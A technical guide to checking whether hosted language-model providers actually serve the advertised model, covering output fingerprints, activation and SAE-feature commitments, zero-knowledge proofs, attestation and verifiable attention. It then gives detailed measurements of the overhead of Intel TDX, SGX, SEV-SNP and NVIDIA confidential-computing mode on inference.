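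Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested the tools' reliability on their own endpoints, some of which served the claimed model and some a substitute. LLMmap missed 5% of the known substitutions and Model Equality Testing missed 18.67%. The researchers treat a fingerprint match as evidence of substitution but not proof, and they don't extend the figure to the 14 services they didn't test.

The strangest result was for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three services passed the identity check for this model, yet its accuracy on a medical exam was about 37% through them, compared with 83.8% through Google's own service. The performance data can't establish the cause.

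### Evidence from inside the model

A cooperative provider can also return data from inside the model. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called hidden states or activations, which differ much more between models than the final wording does. In *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), the provider compresses the last layer's hidden states to about 4 KB and returns them with the answer. A platform that connects customers and providers has trained a small network to identify the prompt's words from these numbers. The network succeeds only with hidden states from the right model, so the customer can check the model by comparing the network's output with the prompt.

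SVIP adds a secret that the provider doesn't know. Without it, a provider could skip the model and search for numbers that satisfy the network, an attack that worked 99.9% of the time. With open models of 13 to 70 billion parameters, the check wrongly rejected the right model 3.49% of the time and accepted a smaller one less than 3% of the time. The check takes less than 0.01 seconds per prompt, and 30 prompts are enough to make either kind of error very unlikely.

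Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, objects that the provider can run two models, using a cheaper one to write the customer's answer and the advertised one only to pass SVIP's check. This is possible because SVIP does not tie the hidden states to the text the customer receives.

Liu's remedy is to make the provider commit itself before it knows what the verifier will ask:

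1. At every position in the text, the provider feeds the activations from one agreed layer into a sparse autoencoder, a public network that turns them into a list of features, few of which are active at once. It keeps the 32 strongest.
2. It builds a hash tree over these lists and sends the root with the answer. The hashes also cover the prompt and the answer.
3. The verifier picks random positions, and the provider has to reveal the lists there.
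4. The verifier checks them against the root and against known patterns of the advertised model.

This check rejected all 17 substitute models that Liu tried, including some fine-tuned to imitate the real model, while a comparable version of SVIP accepted them. The commitment slowed processing by at most 2.1% in batches of 32 requests, and by 18.5% with a single request.

The provider can still run the real model in parallel to produce a valid commitment for the cheap model's answer. Liu argues that the provider would have no motive to do this, because on his system it cost about 97% as much as honest service. That figure comes from one set-up and may not hold on a busy server. The real model would only need to read the finished answer in one pass, as in prefill, which is usually much cheaper than generating it token by token. The largest model Liu tested had 9 billion parameters. He suggests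 a TEE as one way to close this loophole.

### Proofs of the whole computation

A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically that an answer came from the model it committed to. It publishes a commitment to its weights, and for each answer it can prove that some weights matching the commitment produce this answer from this prompt under the stated architecture. The customer learns nothing else about the weights and doesn't have to trust any hardware.

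Liu puts the overhead of proving inference at 1,000 to 10,000 times that of ordinary inference. The zkLLM system takes up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model, and zkGPT takes about 25 seconds for GPT-2, a very small model by current standards. In a June 2026 comparison, zkLLM was still about a hundred times slower than a design that uses a TEE. A provider can reduce the overhead by answering immediately and proving only the requests that an auditor later selects.

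*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, July 2026) showed that a provider can hide a small model inside a large one and still produce valid proofs. Each layer of a language model adds its result to the numbers it receives. If the matrices that produce the result contain only zeros, the layer passes its input on unchanged. A provider could take a model with 8 billion parameters, pad it with such layers until it has 70 billion, and commit to the padded version. It would compute every answer with the small model, and the proofs for the large one would be correct because both models produce the same text. The paper also gives a way to widen the layers without adding anything useful.

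The attack requires secret weights. If the commitment has to match a public release such as Qwen3.8-27B, the provider has no room for padding.

Attestation shares part of this limit. A weights digest identifies a file, but the owner can pad that file with layers of zeros. If the measured code is an ordinary serving engine, the GPU still multiplies those zeros, so the provider pays for a large model's computation while delivering a small model's answers. The provider would save money only by running code that skips the empty layers, which a customer could find by reading the source. If the code is closed as well as the weights, the customer can't check for such code or count on the provider bearing the full computing cost. An outside evaluation tied to the same digest helps in every case because it measures how good the model is, whatever its size.

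### A TEE that checks an untrusted GPU

Protected GPUs are still scarce outside large data centres. Some designs therefore let an ordinary GPU do the heavy arithmetic while a TEE on the CPU checks the results, which is much less work than repeating them. The trick, Freivalds' algorithm, fits in a small example. The TEE asks the GPU to multiply two matrices, A and B, and gets back C:

```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
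    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
```

The TEE picks a random vector, say (1, 1). It multiplies B by the vector to get (11, 15), then A by that to get (41, 93). Multiplying C by (1, 1) also gives (41, 93), so the TEE accepts. If the GPU had returned 51 instead of 50, multiplying C by (1, 1) would have given (41, 94). For matrices with n rows and columns, each check takes about n² steps instead of n³. With a vector such as (1, 0), the TEE would miss the error, so it picks the vector at random after the GPU has answered.

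This method is harder to apply to language models because attention, the step that relates each token to all earlier ones, creates very large intermediate results that have to travel between GPU and TEE. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriAttn, which does the attention arithmetic on the GPU and verifies it on an Intel TDX machine. If the KV cache outgrows the GPU's memory while the model is writing, the TEE does part of the arithmetic itself to reduce data transfer. With prompts of 6,000 tokens, the first word arrived 2.6 to 3.4 times sooner than with the earlier split between TEE and GPU. For answers of 10,000 tokens, each token took roughly a fifth to a quarter of the time. These figures compare VeriAttn with slower protected designs and don't measure what it costs a provider relative to an ordinary GPU.

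Chen and colleagues leave confidentiality out of scope, and the GPU's operator may see the firm's contract. The firm would still need the weights digest, and a key stolen from the Intel processor would defeat the check.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) uses a TEE only in disputes. Its serving software produces exactly the same bytes on every run on the same type of GPU. An operator without a TEE signs each result and publishes an encrypted record. Anyone can challenge a result, and a TEE then repeats the computation and compares the bytes, with financial penalties for fraud. This check needs no statistics, but it happens only if somebody issues a challenge.

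*Trust, but verify* (2025) statistically compares answers from machines in a decentralised network and penalises outliers. Sun and colleagues are sceptical of comparing providers, because it at least doubles the customer's bill and one company may secretly own several of the machines.

### Choosing and combining checks

| Method | When to use it | What a pass shows | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a local copy | Open weights, no help from the provider | Answers to the test prompts resemble the right model's; an 8-bit copy may pass too | Under $1 in requests, plus a GPU for the local copy |
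| Multiple-choice fingerprint | Closed model with an official service to compare against | The endpoint behaves like the official one on these questions | Up to about $0.05 per audit, for the models priced |
| Reasoning-effort test | Reseller of a reasoning model | Paying for more effort gets better answers than paying for less | From 14 requests |
| SVIP | Open weights, a cooperative provider and a platform | The right model read the prompt, though another may have answered | Under 0.01 seconds per prompt |
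| Liu's commitments | Open weights and a public autoencoder, with a cooperative provider | The provider probably ran the right model over this text | 2.1% to 18.5%, depending on the batch |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Few, important answers | The answer follows from the committed weights | 1,000 to 10,000 times ordinary inference |
| VeriAttn | CPU with a TEE, ordinary GPU | The GPU did its share of the attention arithmetic correctly | Depends on the model and the length of the text |
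| Attestation with a weights digest | Provider with TEEs on CPU and GPU | Approved code loaded exactly these weights, if the hardware is sound | The slowdown of the TEE |

The firm should use attestation for every request if it can and run an output test from time to time, because the two fail for different reasons. Attestation covers quantized copies and occasional substitution, which output tests mostly miss. An output test doesn't depend on any signing key, so it might still expose a reseller that forged its quotes and served Qwen3.6-27B. It might also reveal that somebody overwrote the weights after loading. A forger who served an 8-bit copy of the right model would probably evade both checks.

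The firm could rent a GPU for a day, load the published weights and run the rank-based procedure on 100 clauses from old, harmless contracts. It should send the clauses to the provider through its usual account, mixed in with real work, so that they look like its other requests. It also has to copy the provider's settings exactly, including any system prompt.

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated every month, has a 46% chance of flagging an honest provider at least once in a year. After one failure, the firm should therefore check the settings and run the test again with new clauses. If the second test also fails while the attestation still passes, the firm should stop sending contracts and ask the provider to explain the difference. Signed answers, as in Guan's AEX, help because the provider can't deny having sent them.

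## Measuring the overhead on CPUs

The overhead of attestation is the speed the provider loses by running the model in a TEE. A model can run on a CPU alone, inside an enclave or a confidential VM, in which case the firm has no GPU report to check. For small models on one processor, the loss is about 5% to 11% in the best measurements. That figure can more than double with a poor configuration or halve with a different baseline.

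### Where a protected CPU loses time

Memory encryption mostly slows reads, because a program has to wait for them, while writes go to the processor's cache first and reach memory later (Intel, *Trust Domain Extensions on 4th Gen Xeon Processors*). *Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024) measured an extra 16 nanoseconds per random read on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. Peak memory bandwidth fell by 2.9% on average with AMD and 7.9% with Intel. Bandwidth matters for language models because each decoding step reads all the weights from memory again.

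Virtual machines add a second source of overhead. The processor must translate each address a program in a VM uses twice, first into one of the VM's physical addresses and then into the real location in memory. It keeps recent translations in a small cache, the TLB, and looks up the others in tables in memory. On AMD machines, the processor also checks that a private page belongs to the VM each time the page is accessed, as Asad and colleagues describe.

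An SGX enclave avoids the second translation but has to exit whenever the program needs the operating system, for example to read a file. Each exit saves the enclave's state and empties the caches. The enclave's protected memory is also limited, so if the program needs more, the processor encrypts pages, moves them to ordinary memory and verifies them when they return. Chen and colleagues consider confidential VMs more suitable for large models partly for this reason.

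Confidential VMs have exits too, to the hypervisor, and Misono and colleagues found that these took 240% longer than in an ordinary VM on AMD and 472% longer on Intel. Exits can slow even a program that only does arithmetic. When they ran BERT-Large, an older language model, throughput fell by 16% on an AMD VM with 64 virtual cores and by 18% on an Intel VM with 56. The threads kept sleeping while they waited for each other, and the Intel VM called the host about 99,000 times a second. Making idle cores wait actively instead of sleeping reduced the losses to 2.3% and 4.3%, but every core then appeared fully busy to the host.

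Larger servers have two processors, each in its own socket with its own memory. Data moving between them crosses an encrypted link, which adds another delay.

Some of the overhead occurs only at start-up. A confidential VM has to accept each piece of memory before first using it, and filling 32 GB for the first time took 29 seconds on TDX, compared with 15 seconds in an ordinary VM. When the same memory was filled again, the difference was under 5%.

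### Llama 2 on Xeon servers

The most detailed study of language models in CPU TEEs is by Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich, from September 2025. Intel supplied hardware and additional support. The researchers ran Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on two servers, one with two 32-core Xeon processors and one with two 60-core ones. They compared bare metal (Linux running directly on the machine), an ordinary VM, an SGX enclave with Gramine, and a TDX machine. Each experiment produced at least 1,000 tokens, with 16 or 8 bits per weight.

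On a single socket, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 128, the throughput losses were:

| Set-up | Loss against bare metal | Loss against an ordinary VM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VM | 1.8% to 5.4% | – |
| SGX with Gramine | 4.8% to 6.2% | not given |
| TDX | 5.5% to 10.7% | 3.0% to 7.0% |

SGX was faster than TDX because an enclave runs directly on the host, without the overhead of virtualization. The protection itself adds about the same overhead in both. In every case the next token arrived within 200 milliseconds, the study's estimate of how long a person takes to read a word.

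The researchers also timed each part of the model under TDX. Self-attention and one of the multiplication steps that follow it slowed down the most in absolute terms. Both move a lot of data, so they identify memory encryption as a major cause.

A service that looks up documents before answering lost about the same amount, 6% to 7%, with its search database also running in the TDX machine.

### How the baseline changes the headline

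Suppose a server produces 100 tokens per second on bare metal. An ordinary VM on the same server loses 5%, which leaves 95. Turning on TDX takes 6% of those 95, which leaves 89.3. In general, if v is the loss from the VM and t the further loss from TDX, the total is

1 − (1 − v)(1 − t) = v + t − vt

In this case, that gives 0.05 + 0.06 − 0.003 = 0.107, or 10.7%.

The reported overhead of TDX depends on the baseline and on whether throughput or time is measured. Throughput is 6% lower than in an ordinary VM, and a seller of TDX machines can truthfully report that figure because its customers would otherwise have rented such a VM. A critic can report the 10.7% loss against bare metal, which means each token takes 12% longer (100 / 89.3 = 1.12). The translation firm's reseller already rents VMs, so the 6% is the relevant figure, and the reseller would need about 6.4% more machines to serve the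 same traffic.

Dell Technologies reports an overhead of 1.7% to 2.9% for Llama 2 7B under TDX. The test measured the time to the next token with one request at a time, and the baseline was the same VM without TDX, so the figure leaves out the overhead of virtualization. For training on Xeon machines, Google Cloud reports a speed-up over an older type of VM of 4.54 times without TDX and 4.14 times with it. These figures imply that TDX reduced training speed by about 9%, though Google Cloud doesn't state an overhead directly.

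Intel's processors can also encrypt the memory of ordinary VMs, or let them bypass the encryption. If the baseline VM's memory is encrypted, the comparison understates the overhead of TDX. *Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (Intel® TDX) Performance Analysis Reference Documentation* (Sebastian, Gao and Chen, 2024) therefore recommends testing memory latency with encryption off, on and bypassed.

Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, compared running a model through an attested service with running it directly inside the same TDX machine. The service added 0.23 to 0.27 seconds per request, regardless of model size. The median overhead was 14% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 2.6% for one with 8 billion, because the larger model takes longer to answer. Like PAL\*M's figures, these exclude the slowdown from TDX itself.

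### Two sockets and the size of memory pages

Chrapek and colleagues found much larger losses when a model ran across both sockets. TDX lost 12% to 24% against bare metal, and the overhead of SGX rose to as much as 230%. (A server can't lose more than 100% of its throughput, so this last figure has to mean added time. An answer that took 10 seconds would take 33.)

The encrypted link explains part of this, but the placement of data matters more, at least for SGX. A program on a two-socket (NUMA) server runs best if each processor mostly uses the memory attached to it. The SGX driver presented all the memory as one block, so a program could end up with its data on one socket and half its threads on the other. The TDX driver did not apply the researchers' settings for which socket's memory to use. They had to spread the 70-billion-parameter model over both sockets, and the next token no longer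 arrived within 200 milliseconds.

Xeon processors can also divide one socket into several memory domains, which normally speeds up machine learning. The TEE drivers didn't support this feature either, and turning it on raised the overhead from about 5% to 42%.

Newer versions of Linux should handle memory placement better. Garg (2025), in *[PATCH kvm-next V11 0/7] Add NUMA mempolicy support for KVM guest-memfd*, explains that Linux ignored the operator's settings and spread the private memory of such VMs over the sockets by its default rules. Christopherson, in *[GIT PULL] KVM*, submitted a fix for Linux 6.19 in November 2025, and the maintainer accepted it. The ETH Zurich measurements predate this fix, so the TDX losses on two sockets may now be smaller, although the link between the sockets still encrypts its traffic.

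Page size was another problem. Linux allocates memory in pages, and each translation in the TLB covers one page. The firm's 54 GB of weights fill about 13 million pages of 4 KB, 26,000 pages of 2 MB or 51 pages of 1 GB. With larger pages, the processor finds more of the translations it needs in the TLB. TDX used 2 MB pages even when the researchers had reserved 1 GB ones, and in an ordinary VM the smaller pages alone added 3.2% to 5.2% overhead. Yamahata (2024), in *[PATCH v7 00/13] KVM TDX*, explains that TDX has this limit because converting a whole 1 GB page to private memory takes too long.

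Some servers may not be able to use even 2 MB pages. In January 2026, Zhao, in *[PATCH v3 00/24] KVM*, was still asking other kernel developers to review the code that lets standard Linux use them for TDX, and the code works only with newer versions of Intel's TDX module. A host without this support has to use 4 KB pages, so it could lose more performance than the servers in the study did.

### Matrix units, batches and long prompts

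Recent Xeon processors contain AMX, a set of circuits for multiplying matrices. With 16-bit numbers, AMX made little difference to speed with one request at a time but multiplied it with large batches. AMX also reduced TDX's overhead, by up to 30% for latency and up to 2% for throughput. The researchers measured latency on two sockets and attribute the larger reduction to less traffic between the sockets.

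Without AMX, 8-bit throughput fell by as much as 96% because the serving software had no efficient 8-bit code for the processor's older arithmetic units. TDX did not cause this loss, but someone benchmarking carelessly could easily report it as security overhead.

A TEE slows data movement more than arithmetic. Batching reduces this overhead because the requests in a batch share each read and decryption of the weights. In the study, 8-bit models lost 9% to 11% of their throughput at small batches and 6% or less from a batch of 64. At 16 bits, the loss fell to 2% at a batch of 64 but was 4% to 7% at around 512, where throughput levelled off. The time to the next token improved less clearly, because larger batches also send more data between the sockets.

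Longer prompts also reduced the overhead, up to 2,048 tokens, because the processor did more arithmetic for each read of the weights. Beyond that length the overhead rose again, since the KV cache had grown so large that each new token required many reads from main memory.

### Cost per token against a protected GPU

A GPU is much faster than a CPU but also costs more to rent. The cost of a million tokens is

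hourly price × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × tokens per second)

Chrapek and colleagues calculated the cost per token of running Llama 2 7B on TDX with different numbers of cores, using Google's spot prices, and compared it with the cost on an H100 in CC mode. CC mode slowed the H100 by 4% to 8%. For single requests, the GPU cost up to twice as much per token, because a small model serving one user leaves most of an H100 idle. The CPU's cost advantage shrank as the batch size grew and disappeared at 128.

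The CPU's advantage disappeared sooner with longer prompts. At a batch size of 4, doubling the prompt length turned an 86% advantage for the CPU into a 10% disadvantage. Longer prompts favor GPUs, which are best at arithmetic, because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length but only in proportion to the batch size.

Adding cores helped only up to about 32, after which memory became the bottleneck. The researchers suggest that the previous generation of Xeon may be a better buy, since it is almost half the price, though up to 40% slower. Even if it were 40% slower, it would cost about a sixth less per token.

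These results depend on spot prices and on a model that is small by current standards. In a more recent comparison by Li and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B at about 4 bits produced 1.98 tokens per second on a TDX machine with eight virtual cores, and 72.45 on an NVIDIA H20 in CC mode. For one request at a time, the GPU machine is therefore cheaper per token if it rents for less than about 37 times the price of the CPU machine. They recommend the CPU for jobs that can wait, such as drafting minutes, and a protected GPU for conversations with the 8-billion-parameter model. They didn't run the same test on an unprotected CPU, so their results don't show how much TDX slowed the model.

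### DeepSeek under TDX

Dong and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of the DeepSeek Model in Confidential Computing Environment*, tested three small models from the DeepSeek-R1 family and got a surprising result:

| Model | Without TDX, tokens per second | With TDX | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10.25 | 25.67 | 150% faster |
| 7 billion | 8.53 | 6.42 | 25% slower |
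| 14 billion | 7.13 | 3.44 | 52% slower |

The original study suggests that small models ran faster under TDX because it runs the CPU more efficiently for them. A follow-up with more models, *Distilled Large Language Model in Confidential Computing Environment for System-on-Chip Design* (2025), attributes the speedup to the way TDX configures the processor's instruction set. Neither explanation is convincing, since encryption and extra checks can't make the same program two and a half times faster on the same cores.

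The two set-ups were probably not equivalent. The baseline was a container with limited cores and memory, not an ordinary VM with the same settings as the TDX machine. The paper also gives the TDX machine 32 cores in its table but 62 in its text. The server had the same two 32-core processors as one of the ETH Zurich servers, so a 62-core VM would have had to span both sockets, which could explain much of the slowdown for the larger models. The figures therefore indicate how slow a DeepSeek model may be on such a server, but they don't isolate how much of that slowness is due to TDX.

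### AMD systems and larger models

Chrapek and colleagues left AMD out because its protection works in a similar way to TDX. The measurements that exist for SEV-SNP vary widely:

- *Parma* (2023) found a loss of 26% on an NVIDIA Triton inference server, and an average of 13% on a standard set of CPU benchmarks, where individual programs lost between 1% and 38%.
- Misono and colleagues' BERT test lost 16%, or 2.3% with active waiting.
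- *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) found a loss of 0.77% on multiplying a matrix by a vector.

The last test resembles decode, which consists largely of such multiplications, but the test's speed depended on the processor, not on memory. A language model must fetch gigabytes of weights for every token, so it will probably lose more than 0.77%. *Query Cost Model Calibration in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) found that the loss from SEV-SNP in databases also varied strongly with how a query moved its data. A provider with AMD machines should measure its own model instead of relying on a published percentage.

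The ETH Zurich results hold fairly well for other small models of the same general design. Llama 3 8B, Qwen 7B and three others lost 3.1% to 13.1%. Qwen3.8-27B may have a similar loss on one socket, but the CPU would be slow even without protection. The memory of one socket in the study can deliver at most about 307 GB per second, so reading 54 GB for each token limits a single request to 5.7 tokens per second. A 10% loss would reduce that to 5.1.

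The full DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which at 8 bits need more memory than either of the study's servers has. On the LMSYS blog (2025), Intel engineers describe serving it from a single newer server with Xeon 6 processors, two to four times faster per token than with llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on CPUs, but they didn't use a TEE. A model of that size is likely to need both sockets, so the 12% to 24% loss is a better first guess than the single-socket figures. Models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning also build up large KV caches, which the study found raise the overhead.

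### Configuring and testing a server

A provider that wants to run a model in a CPU TEE can avoid most of the large losses:

1. Choose a model that fits in one socket's memory, and keep the VM's cores, memory and devices on that socket. If the model needs both, use Linux 6.19 or later and check where the memory actually is.
2. Turn off the division of a socket into smaller memory domains.
3. Check the page size. Zhao's patches come with a counter on the host that shows how many 2 MB pages are in use. An operator who reserves 1 GB pages for a TDX machine gains nothing.
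4. Use serving software that supports AMX at the chosen precision. In the study, Intel's extension for PyTorch was much faster than the alternatives, with vLLM taking about 50% longer and Hugging Face's library about twice as long.
5. Give the VM one thread per physical core, since the second thread on each core only added noise. With SGX, reserve as much protected memory as the processor allows.
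6. Batch requests where customers can wait, starting at around 64.
7. If the cores often sit idle while threads wait for each other, try active waiting. This makes sense on a dedicated server but wastes capacity on a shared one.

To measure the remaining overhead, the provider should run the same model in the same VM with TDX on and off, with identical cores, page sizes and software, and repeat each run at least three times, as Sebastian and colleagues advise. A third set of runs on bare metal separates the overhead of virtualization from that of TDX. The prompts and batch sizes should come from the provider's real traffic, because the percentage overhead measured with one short prompt at a time can be very different from the percentage under heavy load.

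## Measuring the overhead on one GPU

A CPU in a TEE loses speed largely because it decrypts the weights every time it reads them from memory. A GPU in CC mode mostly avoids this. Once the weights are in its own memory, it calculates almost as fast as an unprotected GPU, and nearly all the overhead comes from exchanging commands and data with the CPU. The overhead therefore depends on how the serving software manages these exchanges. Most published measurements for a single GPU put it between 1% and 40%.

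### Fast arithmetic and a slow link

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that CC mode slowed large matrix multiplications by 0.2% on an NVIDIA B300, a Blackwell GPU. They also recorded 96,000 multiplications as a single CUDA graph, so that the CPU had to send only one command. The graph took 7.04 seconds to run in CC mode and 7.03 seconds without it. A separate memory test ran 9% slower in CC mode, but the graph run, which used 6.4 GB of weights, showed no such slowdown.

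Commands take longer in CC mode because each one crosses an encrypted channel to a small control processor on the GPU. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid found that CC mode added about 12 microseconds to the time needed to submit one operation, raising it from 3.45 to 15.7. Waiting for the GPU to finish took no extra time.

Copies are slower too, since the data has to pass through the encrypted staging buffer. On the B300, this cut the speed of copying to the GPU from 55 GB per second to 11. Asad and Grunseid found that only about one CPU core at a time does this encryption for each GPU. Adding threads slowed copying further, from 10.2 GB per second with one thread to 5.4 with 16. Yin and Wang copied faster by opening several CUDA contexts, which are separate sessions with the GPU. On an RTX Pro 6000, 24 contexts together reached about 35 GB per second, compared with 5 for one.

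CC mode hurts serving software most by preventing copies from overlapping with other work. Normally, a program can request a copy and carry on while the hardware moves the data. Yin and Wang found that in CC mode, the same request blocks the program until the transfer is complete. Small copies can't run in parallel either. A 32-byte copy from the GPU took 40 microseconds with one queue and 39 with sixteen.

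This affects every decode step, because the CPU needs a copy of the tokens the GPU has just chosen. The copy is only a few hundred bytes, and serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang normally hide the delay by preparing the next step at the same time, which is called overlap scheduling. In CC mode the engine has to wait for the copy, which leaves the GPU idle. When Asad and Grunseid ran a small model this way, GPU utilization fell from 74% to 57%, and power draw fell from 687 to 543 watts because of the idle time.

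CC mode also reserves 700 MB of GPU memory on a B200. That is less than half a per cent of the total.

### Results on the H100 and H200

The 4% to 8% overhead that Chrapek and colleagues measured on an H100 is among the lowest results for NVIDIA's Hopper generation. Two other studies found higher overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) used an H100 rented from Google. In *ENCLAVEX* (2026), Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues used their own server with an H200. Their system also attests individual programs inside the confidential VM, which added no measurable overhead to inference.

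| Source | GPU and model | Baseline | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 NVL, Llama 2 7B | A separate rented VM without CC mode | 7.5%, falling to 4.4% with larger batches and longer prompts |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, Mistral-7B | The same machine type without CC mode | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | The same machine type without CC mode | 17.5% |
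| Schambach and colleagues | H200 NVL, Llama 3.1 8B at 8 bits | An ordinary VM with CC mode off | About 39%, falling to 26% with larger batches |
| Yin and Wang | H200, Qwen3.6-27B at 8 bits | An ordinary VM on the same GPU | 11.2% |

Some of these percentages are lower than the published ones. With Mistral-7B, Wang and colleagues measured 1,459 tokens per second without protection and 1,239 with it. They divided the difference, 220, by the protected speed and reported a gap of 17.7%. Dividing by the unprotected speed gives the share of speed lost, 15.0%.

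Schambach and colleagues also seem to have divided by the slower speed, so the table assumes they did. They report an overhead of up to 62.8% in throughput and up to 73.9% in the time between tokens. If CC mode had removed 62.8% of the throughput, each token would have taken 2.7 times as long, but they measured at most 1.74 times.

Even after this correction, their loss is several times what Chrapek and colleagues found with a model of similar size. Their tests used 8-bit weights and TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's optimised serving engine, on a newer GPU. These all shorten each decode step, so a fixed delay probably made up a larger share of it. The H100 result also compares two different rented machines, so a difference of a few per cent is hard to attribute to CC mode alone.

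### When the server is full

Wang and colleagues also raised the number of requests kept in progress until throughput stopped growing. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the unprotected server's throughput levelled off at 1.01 requests per second with 40 requests in progress. In CC mode, it levelled off at 0.84 requests per second with 32 in progress.

Between those two points, customers can wait far longer than the loss of throughput suggests. With 32 requests in progress, the typical wait for the first token was 2.9 seconds without protection and 20.8 seconds in CC mode, because only the protected server was full. With 40 or 50 in progress, both were full, and the difference was 9.7%. A provider that sized its service from a test at low load would not have expected the delay at 32 requests.

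They also report that CC mode lengthened the average wait for the first token by 21.8% with Mistral-7B, from 280 to 341 seconds. Nearly all of that time was spent in a queue, because the test sent ten requests per second to a server that could finish about 1.5, judging by their other test. The 21.8% therefore mostly measures how much faster the queue grows when throughput drops by 15%. A customer of a service with spare capacity would notice much less added delay.

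Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity for a similar machine. This fits their results, since making up for a 17.5% loss of throughput takes 21% more machines. They didn't profile the server, so they can't say which part of the protection caused the loss.

### The time added to one decode step

Asad and Grunseid offer a simple way to predict the overhead of decode. Let s be the time one step takes without protection, n the number of commands the CPU submits during the step, and c the extra time per command. Then

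share of throughput lost = nc / (s + nc)

They tested this on a B200 with Qwen3.5-9B, running eight requests at a time in vLLM. Without protection the server produced 1,772 tokens per second. Each step produces eight tokens, so a step took 8 / 1,772 seconds, or 4.51 milliseconds. vLLM records most of the GPU's work as CUDA graphs but breaks the recording at every attention layer, which leaves about 185 commands per step. At 12 microseconds each, CC mode should add

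185 × 12 microseconds = 2.22 milliseconds

The predicted step time is 4.51 + 2.22 = 6.73 milliseconds. The server produced 1,179 tokens per second in CC mode, or 6.79 milliseconds per step. The formula predicts a loss of 33%, and the measured loss was 33.5%.

The delay matters less when each step takes longer, as it does with larger batches, or when the CPU sends fewer commands:

| Case | Step without protection | Commands | Time added | Throughput lost |
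|---|---|---|---|---|
| The measured case, 8 requests | 4.51 ms | 185 | 2.22 ms | 33% |
| A larger batch | 15 ms | 185 | 2.22 ms | 13% |
| A batch larger still | 30 ms | 185 | 2.22 ms | 7% |
| 8 requests, almost everything in one CUDA graph | 4.51 ms | 5 | 0.06 ms | 1.3% |

Only the first row is a measurement. The others apply the formula to invented values.

Asad and Grunseid tested full CUDA graphs on the stripped-down decoder described at the start, which runs without serving software. When the CPU submitted all 181 operations one by one, CC mode lengthened the step from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds, reducing throughput by 58%. With the whole step in one graph, CC mode lengthened it from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds, reducing throughput by 3.4%.

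The overhead per command isn't always 12 microseconds. In the same experiment, dividing the extra 3.71 milliseconds by 181 commands gives about 20 microseconds each. The close match with vLLM also isn't a fully independent check, because Asad and Grunseid got their count of 185 by dividing the measured increase by 12 microseconds. The formula is good for a first estimate, but before a purchase it's safer to count the commands and time them on the server in question.

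### From 39% to under 1% on a B200

The formula leaves out overlap scheduling, which made the biggest difference in the tests of complete serving software. Asad and Grunseid ran three models on one B200 with SGLang, each time against the same machine without TDX or CC mode:

| Model | Software | Requests in progress | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Standard release, overlap on | 16 to 64 | 34.4% to 38.9% |
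| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | Standard release, overlap off | 16 to 64 | 2.8% to 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, quantized | Patched version | 1 to 32 | –0.2% to 0.6% |

Nemotron has layers that carry a running state from one step to the next, so SGLang has to turn overlap off for it whether or not CC mode is on. Because overlap is already off, CC mode adds little slowdown.

The patches restore the overlap. The most important one moves the copy of the chosen tokens to a separate thread, so the wait no longer holds up the scheduler. Another makes the engine read a different clock when it chooses its GPU code. Serving engines time several versions of an operation and keep the fastest, but CC mode restricts the usual GPU timers so that nobody can use them to spy on a computation, and the engine may then choose a slower version. A third patch stops the software from requesting a kind of fast-copy memory that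 confidential VMs don't support.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* includes the copy thread, the new clock, and CUDA graphs for prefill among its fixes. NVIDIA reports losses of 1.0% to 7.5% with these fixes for a much larger model on a multi-GPU B300 system. Asad and Grunseid note that the copy thread was not yet standard in released serving engines, so a provider has to check for it.

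The paper's headline reduction in performance loss, from 39% to under 1%, compares an 8-billion-parameter model before the patches with a 72-billion-parameter model after them. A larger model takes longer per step, so the same delay would have slowed it proportionally less even without the patches. The paper has better evidence from a test on a single GPU, where the patches shortened the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching the unprotected speed. The paper doesn't name the model in that test, but the times are close to those of Qwen3-8B, which took 8.28 milliseconds in CC mode and 5.48 without it, so the patches probably work for small models too. In ten further tests of the 72-billion-parameter model with different prompt and answer lengths, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

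### Default settings on a B300

Yin and Wang tested a B300 with vLLM and got different results. Dense models, which use all their weights for every token, lost 13.0% and 14.2% of their throughput. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, lost 24.7% and 27.6%, probably because they need more small exchanges with the CPU at each step. A server that received only about one request per second lost 1.1%, because it had spare capacity.

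One of the dense models was Qwen3.6-27B, the predecessor of the model the translation firm pays for. A closer look at it, with 128 requests in progress, gave these speeds in tokens per second:

| | Overlap on | Overlap off |
|---|---|---|
| Without protection | 4,522 | 4,153 |
| In CC mode | 3,550 | 4,104 |

Overlap makes the server faster without protection but slower in CC mode, because the software still does the extra work of arranging copies that can't overlap. The provider can switch overlap off with one command-line option.

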